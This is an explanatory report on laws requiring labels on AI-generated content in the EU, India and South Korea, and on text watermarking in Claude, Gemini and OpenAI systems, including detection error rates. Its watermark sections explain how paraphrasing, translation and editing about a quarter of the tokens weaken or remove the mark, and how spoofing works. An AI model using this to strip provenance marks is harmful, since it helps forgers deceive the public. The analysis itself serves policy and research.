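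A video must show the icon at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start or, for now, another sound signal that the deployer explains to the public. For text, the icon can go near the headline. The code requires that people notice the icon under normal conditions without clicking on anything, but unlike the Chinese standard, it sets no minimum height or duration. This wording can apply to phones, billboards and smart glasses, but it leaves more room for disputes over whether a small or brief label is enough.

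### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of the 266, 103 signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Several makers of widely used generators are not among them: Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI.

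These companies still have to comply with Article 50 if they offer generators in the EU, and their absence from the list is not evidence that they don't. But they have to prove compliance in another way. Under the guidelines, non-signatories should compare their own measures with those in the code and expect more requests for information. Authorities can also treat a signatory's adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. So the code is likely to become the standard for everyone, even though signing is voluntary. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose.

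The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much synthetic content the code covers. Seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann and seven of the media agency Universal Media count as 14 signatories, while Google counts as one. The share of synthetic media that comes from signatories' generators would be more informative, but readers cannot calculate it from the list.

### Is the mayor's forger a deployer?

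If a company placed its generator on the EU market, it must now mark the mayor's video. The private person who posts the video does not have to label it, although the Commission took the view in May 2026 that they do.

The European Commission's draft guidelines (2026) limited the exemption for "purely personal, non-professional" activity. The exemption would not have covered a person who published a deepfake that could affect debate on a matter of public interest. In the draft's example, someone who made a deepfake of their town's mayor to criticize local policy and shared it publicly on social media would have had to label it. The draft also denied the exemption to criminal activities, even unpaid ones.

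The final guidelines drop both limits. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, confirms that private uploaders are exempt. The Commission says that comments on the draft informed the final text, but the guidelines do not explain why it dropped the limits.

There are good arguments for the exemption. Under the draft, people would have had to guess before posting whether their joke might influence public debate, and they could have faced fines designed for companies if they guessed wrong. Market surveillance authorities, which normally check products, would have had to police individuals' political posts. However, the final version exempts some of the deepfakes most likely to mislead voters. A determined forger would have ignored the labeling duty anyway, but the mayor could at least have complained to an authority about the missing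 label.

The exemption does not apply if the uploader regularly earns money from the activity or acts for a professional deployer. An influencer who makes a living from such videos has to label them. The case of a party volunteer is less certain. If the party directs the work, it is probably the deployer and must ensure that the video is labeled. If the volunteer acts alone, the exemption probably applies. Neither viewers nor the platform can tell these cases apart by watching the video.

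The Court of Justice could still adopt an interpretation close to the draft's. The words "purely personal" are in the Act itself, and the final guidelines still require a person to act in both a personal and a non-professional capacity. Accusing a mayor of corruption in front of a whole town might not count as purely personal.

### What platforms must do instead

A platform that only hosts a finished video is not a deployer, because deployers decide whether and how to use an AI system. If the platform builds a video generator into its app, it becomes a provider and must mark what the generator produces. If it makes its own advertisements with an AI system, it becomes a deployer of that system. Neither role requires it to label videos made elsewhere.

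The Digital Services Act (DSA) fills part of this gap. It requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to address systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. One option is to mark deceptive media and give users an easy way to declare it. Unlike Article 50, this option covers fakes made with any technique, so it could apply to a video that someone slowed down without AI to make a mayor seem drunk.

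However, a platform can argue that other measures deal with the risk. The duty also concerns risks across the service, not each individual item, so a fake about a small-town mayor might do serious damage in the town without being a systemic risk for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Smaller platforms have no duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The mayor can also report the video as illegal content, for example if it breaks national defamation law. The DSA requires hosting services of any size to process such reports. They must judge the video by the law it may have broken, whether or not it carries an AI label. A report may get the video taken down, but this route does not help with synthetic videos that are misleading but lawful.

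Platforms could therefore use the marks required by Article 50 to label the video automatically, but neither the AI Act nor the DSA specifically requires them to check for those marks. The code only encourages platform operators that have signed it to preserve metadata. Meta has signed the provider section, but that does not oblige it to label the mayor's video on Facebook or Instagram if the video came from another company's generator.

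### Objections to the rules

Critics can fairly call the code's technical standard vague, because it sets no minimum success rate and no maximum false positive rate. Under the code, marks should withstand compression, cropping, screen recording, filming a screen with a camera, and deliberate attacks. It calls for "a high level of reliability" and low error rates, as far as technically feasible. If one company's detector found its watermark in 60% of screen recordings and another's in 95%, the code provides no threshold for deciding whether the first had failed.

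The drafters had reasons to avoid fixed numbers. A threshold that is demanding for images may be impossible to meet for short text, and one that is demanding today may soon be too easy. These are good reasons not to set permanent thresholds, but the code, which the AI Office is to review at least every two years, could have set provisional ones for each medium, as it did with the 200-token threshold.

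There is also no common benchmark, so for now companies test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice. Authorities can request the documentation and access to the tools, and the AI Office may endorse shared tests later. Meanwhile, the free detectors provide a more independent check than a company's own report. The code guarantees researchers and journalists access with no limit on requests, so they can edit thousands of marked files, run them through a detector and publish the error rates.

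Publishers have a different complaint, expressed in the title of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). The burden on established news organizations is lighter than the title suggests, because they can rely on their existing editorial procedures and need not record each review of an AI-written text. At least three Lithuanian news organizations, 15min, Delfi and Lrytas, have signed the deployer section. Publishers without editorial procedures must set them up, name someone with editorial responsibility and publish contact details. Both groups must label any summary their websites generate automatically after an editor has approved the article, unless someone checks the summary.

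The editorial exception also means that publishers need not tell readers that AI wrote an article if an editor checked it. Some readers would still like to know, but the Act instead gives them a person or company to hold responsible. That works if the review takes place, but the code does not require publishers to document individual reviews. An authority that suspects a website of publishing unchecked AI articles may therefore find it hard to prove that nobody read them first.

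## Watermarking text: Claude and Gemini after the EU rules

A paragraph copied from a chatbot has no metadata, so a provider that wants software to recognize it has to put the signal in the choice of words. Google has done this in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text and that users could not turn the watermark off. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act as the reason. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, so the EU rule also changed the text that users in Brazil or Japan receive.

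*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the protest that followed. Within days, thousands of people had joined online discussions, and some canceled their subscriptions. The most common fear was that the watermark would damage computer code. Others suspected that it secretly identified users. Some critics called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others called it inescapable. A removal tool on GitHub received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

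Anthropic replied that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, readers cannot notice it, and it adds no hidden characters or cost. It also said nobody can trace the watermark to a person, organization or chat. The company conceded that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but expected some of it to survive light editing.

Anthropic also promised a detection service "soon", but by early December 2026 there was still no public detector for text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups, plus some companies that need to check their own output. The EU's code of practice permits this restriction for plain text. Anyone can, however, check a file for Claude's Content Credentials. Anthropic's page lists 19 models with text watermarks,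 including several released before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how freely the model varies its words.

### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it works. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random number normally settles which one it writes. SynthID-Text settles the choice with a knockout tournament that depends on a secret key:

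1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens, four in Google's experiments, to produce a number called a seed. Anyone who has the key and the text can calculate the same seed later.
2. From the seed, it calculates a "g-value" of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The values look random to anyone without the key.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times.
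4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher g-value for that round advances, and chance decides ties. The last one left goes into the text.

Suppose a model has written "The mayor denied taking the" and needs the next word. It gives "money" a probability of 50%, "cash" 25%, and "bribe" and "payment" 12.5% each. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. The g-values here are made up:

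| Candidate | Times drawn | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cash | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bribe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, "cash" beats "money" in two matches, "bribe" beats "money" in another, and "money" advances after a tie with "payment". In round 2, "cash" ties with "bribe" and wins the random tiebreak, while "money" beats the other "cash". In the final, "cash" beats "money" by 1 to 0, and the reader sees an ordinary sentence: "The mayor denied taking the cash."

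If the preceding words had been different, the g-values would have been different too, and "money" might have won. When each match has only two candidates, a word's chance of winning, averaged over all seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. Google calls this configuration non-distortionary. Larger matches produce a stronger signal but reduce quality somewhat. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds. Actually drawing the candidates for that many rounds would take more than a billion draws per token, so the software calculates the result directly, which slowed generation by 0.57% in one test.

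The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recalculates the g-values of every token in a passage and averages them. In the example, "cash" contributes 1, 0 and 1. In unmarked text, zeros and ones are about equally common, so the average is close to 0.5. In watermarked text, the average is higher because tokens with more ones tended to win. The detector flags a passage if its average exceeds a cutoff.

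### Why length and predictability matter

The tournament can leave a signal only if the candidates differ. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the formula for a single round. The winner's g-value is 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two independent draws produce the same word. If both candidates are the same word, the value is 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so the value is 1 three quarters of the time.

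For the sentence about the mayor, C is about 0.34, and the winner has a 1 about 66% of the time. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 99%. C is then about 0.98, and the winner has a 1 only 50.5% of the time, barely more than in unmarked text. Much of a computer program also leaves little choice, because a different symbol would break it. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where only one answer is right, so code carries less of it than most prose and carries it mainly in places such as comments.

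Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages because random variation averages out over many tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, a one-round detector flags a 200-token passage only if its average is above about 0.58, but for 800 tokens the threshold falls to about 0.54. If the watermark raises the average to 0.55, the detector would catch about 18% of 200-token passages and 69% of 800-token passages.

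Watermarks may be harder to detect in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, so the tournament has less effect on which word is chosen.

### An independent test of the open method

Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by comparing about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, both well within chance. Nobody outside Google could check the experiment.

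Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary configuration, on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random starting point, and once without it from a different one. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much answers vary without the watermark.

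They found no measurable loss of quality in prose. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text, by 0.3% on both models. On Llama, changing only the starting point changed perplexity by 1.5%. Another language model compared the answers without knowing which had the watermark and rated most pairs as ties. Human readers might have noticed differences that this model missed, although Google's own smaller study with human raters found none.

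The code test used 364 programming problems with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, against 63.8% of the unmarked ones, and chance is unlikely to explain the 3.1-point loss. Its margin of error extends slightly beyond five points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the results equivalent. The protesters' fear about code therefore had some basis, but the measured loss was small.

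Detection was the weaker part. With the cutoff set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 39% of 200-token watermarked prose passages from each model and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, it did little better than chance. Most code samples were short, and more than a quarter were identical with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues consider the code result a compliance problem because they treat code as subject to the same marking duty as prose. But the European Commission's guidelines exclude code from that duty, so the weak results on prose matter more under EU law.

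Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 readers' letters of 200 tokens each, and 2,000 of them carry the watermark. At these rates, the detector finds 780 and misses 1,220. It also flags 80 of the 8,000 unmarked letters, so about 9% of its 860 flags are wrong. If only 100 of the letters were watermarked, it would find 39 and wrongly flag 99, so most of its flags would be wrong.

The EU code's commitment to mark plain text begins at 200 tokens, a length at which the open method misses about six in ten marked texts. Delbianco and colleagues warn against treating this threshold as the length at which a result supports a firm conclusion. They propose letting detectors also return "inconclusive", and the detector Google released can already return "uncertain".

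These rates come from tests of the open method, not of Claude or Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues used small models, English prompts and a detector that takes a simple average. Google also distributes a trained detector. The companies' own systems may do better, or worse if their models' word choices are more predictable.

### What editing does to the signal

Each token's g-values depend on the four tokens before it, so replacing one word can spoil the evidence from five positions. Delbianco and colleagues calculate the effect of an editor without the key replacing tokens at random. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the evidence intact, and replacing 25% leaves only 24%. The detector cannot identify the spoiled positions, so they dilute the average. To reach the same certainty as before, it would need about three times as much text in the first case and about 18 times as much in the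 second. Edits concentrated in one paragraph do less harm because they leave the rest of the text intact.

OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain, show a similar decline. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. When a quarter of the words were changed, it found 17%. OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. The 80% cannot be compared directly with the 39% for SynthID-Text because the models and texts differed.

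Paraphrasing with a second model weakens the signal much more than light editing does, and translation removes it, according to Nemecek and colleagues. They also cite a theoretical result that anyone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Both complaints from the protest therefore go too far, because a long text keeps its mark through a few corrections but the mark can still be removed. In practice, a detector is most likely to catch people who paste long answers unchanged, and much less likely to catch a forger who expects a check.

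Dathathri and colleagues also list the opposite attack, "spoofing", among the known weaknesses of such watermarks. Someone who learned enough about the pattern could write text that a detector attributes to the model, for example to make a mayor's own statement look machine-written.

### Human text that a model has edited

A watermark shows that a model chose some of the words, but not whose ideas they express. When Claude only proofreads a text, Anthropic says the few words it chooses may not be enough to register, though its help page warns that proofread text can carry a mark. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the full watermark. If a mayor wrote a speech in Polish and had Claude translate it into English, a detector could flag the translation even though every argument was the mayor's own. The Commission's guidelines treat translation as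 a minor edit that needs no mark, so Anthropic goes beyond the EU's requirements by marking translations.

No company has published how often its detector flags human writing that a model has edited. People who work in a second language have more reason to ask for this editing, so a teacher who treated every detected watermark as proof of cheating would penalize them more often than native speakers.

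Forensic detectors are known to flag non-native writers of English more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector looks for the effect of a key, so a simple style should not trigger it, though it may still work better in some languages than in others. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of text watermarks in 11 languages in which both quality and detection varied. Neither finding settles the question for current products, because no company reports results by language.

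### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it used one. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, based on 2024 reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the system had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI's public reasons for not releasing it were that people could easily remove the mark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at ChatGPT's scale, and that the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers.

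On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU "over the coming weeks". Developers anywhere can switch the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organizations access to the detector case by case. It had earlier objected to text watermarking, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes it as an early technology with significant limitations and attributes the change to the AI Act.

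OpenAI designed textGrain to leave some of the randomness in word choice independent of the watermark key, so that repeated answers to one prompt stay varied. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that this design makes detection harder in heavily edited text. In their analysis of a text of n tokens, the share of tokens that keep the watermark shrinks like n^−p, and the model's freedom in choosing words shrinks like n^−q. In its basic form, textGrain is detectable only if p + q is below 1/2, while Gumbel-max, an older watermark, requires 2p + q to be below 1. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, for example, a good detector can still find Gumbel-max but no detector can find textGrain. They also built a simple scheme that preserves randomness but remains detectable in a case where textGrain is not, so the difficulty comes from textGrain's method rather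 than from the aim of keeping answers varied. The theorem applies as texts grow very long, so it doesn't give an error rate for a school essay.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Nemecek and colleagues argue that neither the protesters nor the companies can currently prove most of their claims, and that this is a bigger failure than any flaw in the watermark itself. Outsiders could fully test one of Anthropic's assurances about Claude, that the text contains no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, and it proved true.

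To test whether the watermark affects quality, researchers would need answers from the same model with and without it, but Claude has no setting to turn it on or off. Anthropic does not disclose how strongly it applies the watermark or how much of Claude's output is too predictable to carry it. The private preview should at least let approved researchers measure false positives and the effect of editing on detection.

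OpenAI's optional version for developers could make one of these tests easier. A customer could send the same prompts with the watermark on and off and compare the answers without special permission, though testing detection would still require access to the detector. The method itself is harder to study. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report because the company had released no code. The report did not specify two important settings, so *TextSeal2* chose its own and warned that its results might not match OpenAI's version. OpenAI says it will release the technology as open source.

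The dispute over hidden tracing is harder to settle. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message about the user, and its detector returns only a score. But a company could give each customer a different key and later identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. No outside test could detect this, because each answer would look as ordinary as it would with a single shared key. Nemecek and colleagues present no evidence that Anthropic does this, and the company says it does not, but the public has no independent confirmation.

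An independent auditor could inspect how many keys exist, who holds them and whether the company assigns them to customers. No accredited body does this for text watermarks yet. Nemecek and colleagues also call for a common test protocol and a shared way to query different companies' detectors. Such checks could address fears about tracing and quality, but they would not satisfy users who object to any mark in their text. Auditors would also have to repeat them, because a company could switch from one shared key to separate customer keys without visibly changing the text.

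## India and South Korea: checks by platforms and duties on AI companies

India and South Korea both began requiring labels on AI-generated content in early 2026. India's most demanding rule requires large platforms to determine whether a video is synthetic before they publish it. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties only on companies that develop AI or offer services built on it. The Act does not require people who use those services to label content, and it does not clearly require platforms to keep labels in place.

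### What India counts as synthetic

India amended its IT Rules of 2021 rather than pass a separate AI law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology made the changes on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The rules apply to "intermediaries", services that store or pass on other people's content. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries that follow the rules "safe harbor", meaning legal immunity for what their users post.

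India's new definition of "synthetically generated information", as reproduced by the government information portal Vikaspedia, covers audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that they appear real. The content must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. An AI-generated cartoon dragon therefore needs no label or hidden mark in India, whereas in China its file would need metadata.

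The definition leaves out text, so an invented written quotation from a mayor does not need an AI label. Yet the minister Jitin Prasada included synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes when he described the rules to parliament in August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*.

SCC Online (2026), a legal news service, lists three exclusions:

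- routine or good-faith editing, such as color adjustment or noise reduction, that does not distort the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations and training or research material, including hypothetical examples, unless it produces a false document or record
- use of software only to improve accessibility, quality, translation or searchability, without generating or manipulating any material part of the original

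The third exclusion would cover translated subtitles on a mayor's speech. It probably would not cover a version dubbed in a clone of the mayor's voice, because the software generates the whole soundtrack.

### Some content needs a label and some is banned

Services that offer tools for making synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful material. This includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, false documents, help with obtaining explosives, and deceptive depictions of a real person's identity, voice, actions or statements.

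The fake confession belongs in this banned group. Under Indian rules, the generator should block the video, and adding a small "AI-generated" notice would not necessarily make it lawful. Satire is harder to classify. A prominent label may keep a parody of the mayor from deceiving anyone and so make it lawful. But the generator has to allow or block the clip when the user enters the prompt, before it is clear whether the user will post it as a joke or as news.

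Synthetic content that is not banned needs a clear and noticeable label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata or other provenance data, including a unique identifier that points to the tool used. In practice, "permanent" means only that the service must not offer users a way to remove or hide this data, and the same rule applies to the label.

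The ministry's draft of October 2025 would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of an image and an audio notice to come within the first 10% of a recording. On a standard high-definition frame, a label across the full width would have been at least 108 pixels high, twice the height of the lettering that China requires. Technology companies objected that the 10% figure was too rigid and hard to apply across formats, and the ministry dropped it after the consultation. The law firm AZB & Partners (2026) attributes the ministry's significant changes to the draft, including a new definition of synthetic content, to the feedback it received.

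Without the 10% rule, a creator can label a short film without spoiling the image. But the final text does not set a minimum size for a "prominent" label, as China's standard does.

### What large platforms must check

Stricter duties apply to "significant social media intermediaries", platforms with more than five million users in India, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). Under Rule 4(1A), such a platform must do three things before it publishes an upload:

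1. ask the user whether the content is synthetic
2. use reasonable and appropriate technical measures to check the answer, taking account of the content's type, format and source
3. add a clear and prominent label if the user's answer or the check confirms that the content is synthetic

India requires platforms to run a technical check even when the user declares that nothing is synthetic, whereas China's regulator says platforms need not actively detect AI content. If a file has lost its metadata, the platform may have only a forensic detector to rely on, and the rules set no minimum accuracy for such detectors. According to the law firm Freshfields, open questions include the meaning of "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" and the burden that detection places on platforms.

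A platform that knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, counts as having failed in its due diligence and can lose its safe harbor. The consequences depend on what the content did and which other laws it broke, since losing safe harbor is not itself a fine. If the fake confession led to a defamation suit, for example, the platform could no longer rely on section 79 and would have to defend itself under defamation law. If the content were a harmless unlabeled video of an invented street festival, the platform might face no consequences.

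The same amendment shortened the deadlines for removing content of all kinds, whether or not AI made it:

| What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorized government officer | 3 hours (previously 36) |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours (previously 24) |
| Certain other requests for removal | 36 hours |
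| Other complaints | 7 days |

In India, the mayor could complain of impersonation, and the platform would have two hours to take the video down. It could also suspend the uploader's account while preserving the evidence. If another law required it, the platform would have to tell the mayor who uploaded the video.

### The risk of removing too much

Critics fear that platforms working under these deadlines will delete lawful posts. Platforms have an incentive to do so, because they risk their immunity if they leave up an unlawful video but keep it if they remove a post in compliance with the rules. The ministry's guidance, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *India*, confirms that this protection applies even when an automated tool removes the post. If the post was lawful, the main loss falls on the person who wrote it.

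Suppose a reporter posts a genuine recording of the mayor admitting to a bribe, and the mayor complains that the video is morphed. Two hours is enough time to run a detector, but probably not to find a witness or examine the original phone. A cautious platform would remove the recording before investigating further, and this could happen the day before a vote.

The duty to check uploads produces a different error, the false label. If a detector wrongly flags the reporter's recording, Rule 4(1A) requires the platform to label it rather than remove it. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 2% are synthetic, and its detector finds 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. The platform would correctly label 180,000 items and wrongly label 98,000, so about a third of its labels would be false. The mislabeled posts would stay online, but a false AI label on real evidence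 of corruption would help the mayor dismiss it as fake.

One court case offers some evidence of over-removal. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* (Jha, 2026) describes a petition by Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing. Jain alleges that Meta automatically blocked posts in India by using the name and photographs of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords. The affected posts included a wedding invitation to Gandhi, birthday wishes between party workers and material about his lecture at the University of Chicago. Party members received notices about the posts between 29 September and 23 November 2026. According to the petition, the notices referred to an automated system required under the IT Rules but did not identify any order against the posts.

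The petition challenges Rule 4(4), which the February amendment also rewrote, rather than the labeling rule. Rule 4(4) requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove exact copies of already restricted content. A wedding invitation is unlikely to be an exact copy of a banned post, so if the allegation is true, Meta's system probably went beyond what the rule requires, as critics predict a cautious company will do. But these are one side's claims, and a handful of posts is too few to show how often such mistakes happen.

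X is contesting another part of the removal system. On 14 August it asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join SAHYOG, the central government's portal for removal notices, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). According to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), the government presents the portal as part of its response to deepfakes, along with the detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak.

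The government's guidance partly answers the critics. The three-hour deadline starts only when a platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorized officer, so the platform does not have to guess which posts are illegal. The checks on uploads need only be "reasonable", and the exclusions protect ordinary editing. This answer is fairly good for court orders but weaker for official notices, because the officer works for a government that the post may be about. It does not help with the two-hour deadline, which an ordinary complaint can start. Requiring platforms to restore wrongly removed posts just as quickly would balance the incentives better than promising that removal carries no penalty.

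### South Korea's three disclosure duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it, and its disclosure duties are in Article 31. The law firm Shin & Kim divides them into three:

- Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, for example in the terms of use.
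- They must label the output of generative AI as AI-generated.
- If they provide audio, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, they must disclose that an AI system made them, in a way that users can clearly recognize.

The Act does not specify whether an ordinary label must be visible. The Ministry of Science and ICT addresses this in guidelines it revised on 27 January. Jo (2026) explains in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that a company can choose a visible label or a hidden mark such as metadata. If it chooses the hidden mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the content. For example, a company that makes cartoon images could put metadata in each file and show a message at download, with no visible label on the picture itself.

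In South Korea, realistic deepfakes need a label that people can recognize, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*. The company behind a Korean generator therefore has to disclose clearly that AI made the mayor's confession, whereas the rules in China, the EU and California all let a user obtain a copy without a visible label.

Companies have found the rules confusing. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, of which 212 were about transparency, more than any other subject. Some companies complained to Jo that the extra notice removes most of the benefit of a hidden mark. A legal expert she quotes would rather place the marking duty on model developers, who can build in hidden marks, than on the businesses that use their models.

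### Who counts as a mere user

The Act's duties apply to businesses that develop AI and businesses that use it to provide a product or service. The Act defines a user as someone who receives such a product or service and, according to Shin & Kim, does not cover users.

A company can also count as a user. *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"* (Moon, 2026) reports a lawyer's advice to game developers that a studio is probably just a user if it uses a commercial AI tool internally to draw concept art or write quest text. If the studio builds generative AI into the game, for example to let characters improvise dialogue, it becomes an AI business and must tell players that the game uses generative AI.

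By the same reasoning, a paid campaign consultant who made the mayor's video with a commercial generator would probably count as a user under the Korean Act and have no duty to label it. In the EU, the consultant would be a deployer and would have to label it. The Korean exemption for users therefore covers many professionals as well as private individuals.

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (around $20,000), several hundred times less than the EU's €15 million. The government has also suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, so companies face no fines before late January 2027. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have at least 1 trillion won in worldwide annual revenue, 10 billion won in Korean AI revenue, or a million daily users in Korea.

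### Does the duty work without users and platforms?

The maker of the fake confession could crop out the generator's label and post the video without violating the AI Basic Act. The Act also gives the platform no clear duty to preserve the label. The head of the technology group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee makes this criticism in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (Hong, 2026) and wants a separate law to require platforms to keep labels in place. *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"* (Kim, 2026) reports that other critics, after the EU published its guidelines, called for Korea to assign responsibilities separately for development, operation and distribution.

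The duty is still useful despite the exclusion. Many people repost AI videos without wanting to deceive anyone, and they have no reason to crop out a label. The generator's label then reaches new viewers without anyone else having to act. But the Act offers little protection against a person who wants the video to pass as real, which is when the mayor needs protection most.

Other Korean laws do apply to people who spread fakes. Since January 2024 the election law has banned campaign deepfakes during the 90 days before a vote, whoever makes them. An amended Network Act, in force since 7 July 2026, allows courts to award up to five times the actual damage against people who spread false or manipulated information online. More than 100 days later, people were still confused about whom the higher damages cover, as Park Min-kyung (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ③ 중복 규제에 후속 입법 필요*, reports. It is therefore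 uncertain whether the mayor could claim them from a private person who posted one video. The law also provides for penalties and for deleting or blocking content, which critics worry will discourage lawful speech, according to 서울신문's *입틀막 시작?” vs “가짜뉴스 끝”…7·7 정통망법에 온라인 ‘술렁’* (2026).

These laws give the government a reasonable defense of its narrow labeling duty, because they can punish people who deceive the public without requiring a teenager to label an AI picture of a cat. However, they work after the harm is done. Damages awarded a year later come too late to warn anyone who watches the confession this evening, and a platform that deletes the video may not tell earlier viewers that it was fake.

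The ministry accepts that the Act needs changes. A study group has met 49 times since March to prepare a reform, which the ministry planned to present at a public hearing in December. Hong reports that the central question is whom the Act should cover. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, describes a bill from members of parliament that would exempt simple editing help, such as color correction and background generation. Another bill would settle the division of labor between AI companies by making developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service operators responsible for labels that people can recognize. Under that bill, the uploader of the mayor's video would still have no duty to declare it synthetic.

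### Advertising with AI-made experts

Korea has gone beyond labels for some advertisements. The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has banned the use of AI-generated experts to promote food, drugs and cosmetics. The rules take effect in stages from 27 November 2026. Violators must suspend their business, or their advertising and sales. Under these rules, an advertisement in which an AI-generated doctor recommends a diet pill is illegal even if it is labeled. The AI Basic Act would have been little help here, since a pill company that makes its advertisement with someone else's generator is probably only a user under the Act.

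In December 2025 the government also announced a broader plan to require labels on AI-generated advertisements. The plan would apply to anyone who makes, edits or posts these advertisements, and would forbid others to remove the label. The government intended to introduce this duty through the Network Act, separately from the AI Basic Act.

### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan and Vietnam have imposed similar duties. Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since 18 January 2026, requires synthetic content to carry both a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can perceive. Vietnam's AI law has applied since 1 March 2026, with extra time for systems already in use. Like the EU, Vietnam requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images and video, and those who deploy AI systems to label realistic imitations of people and events.

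## California: disclosure duties in a country without a federal rule

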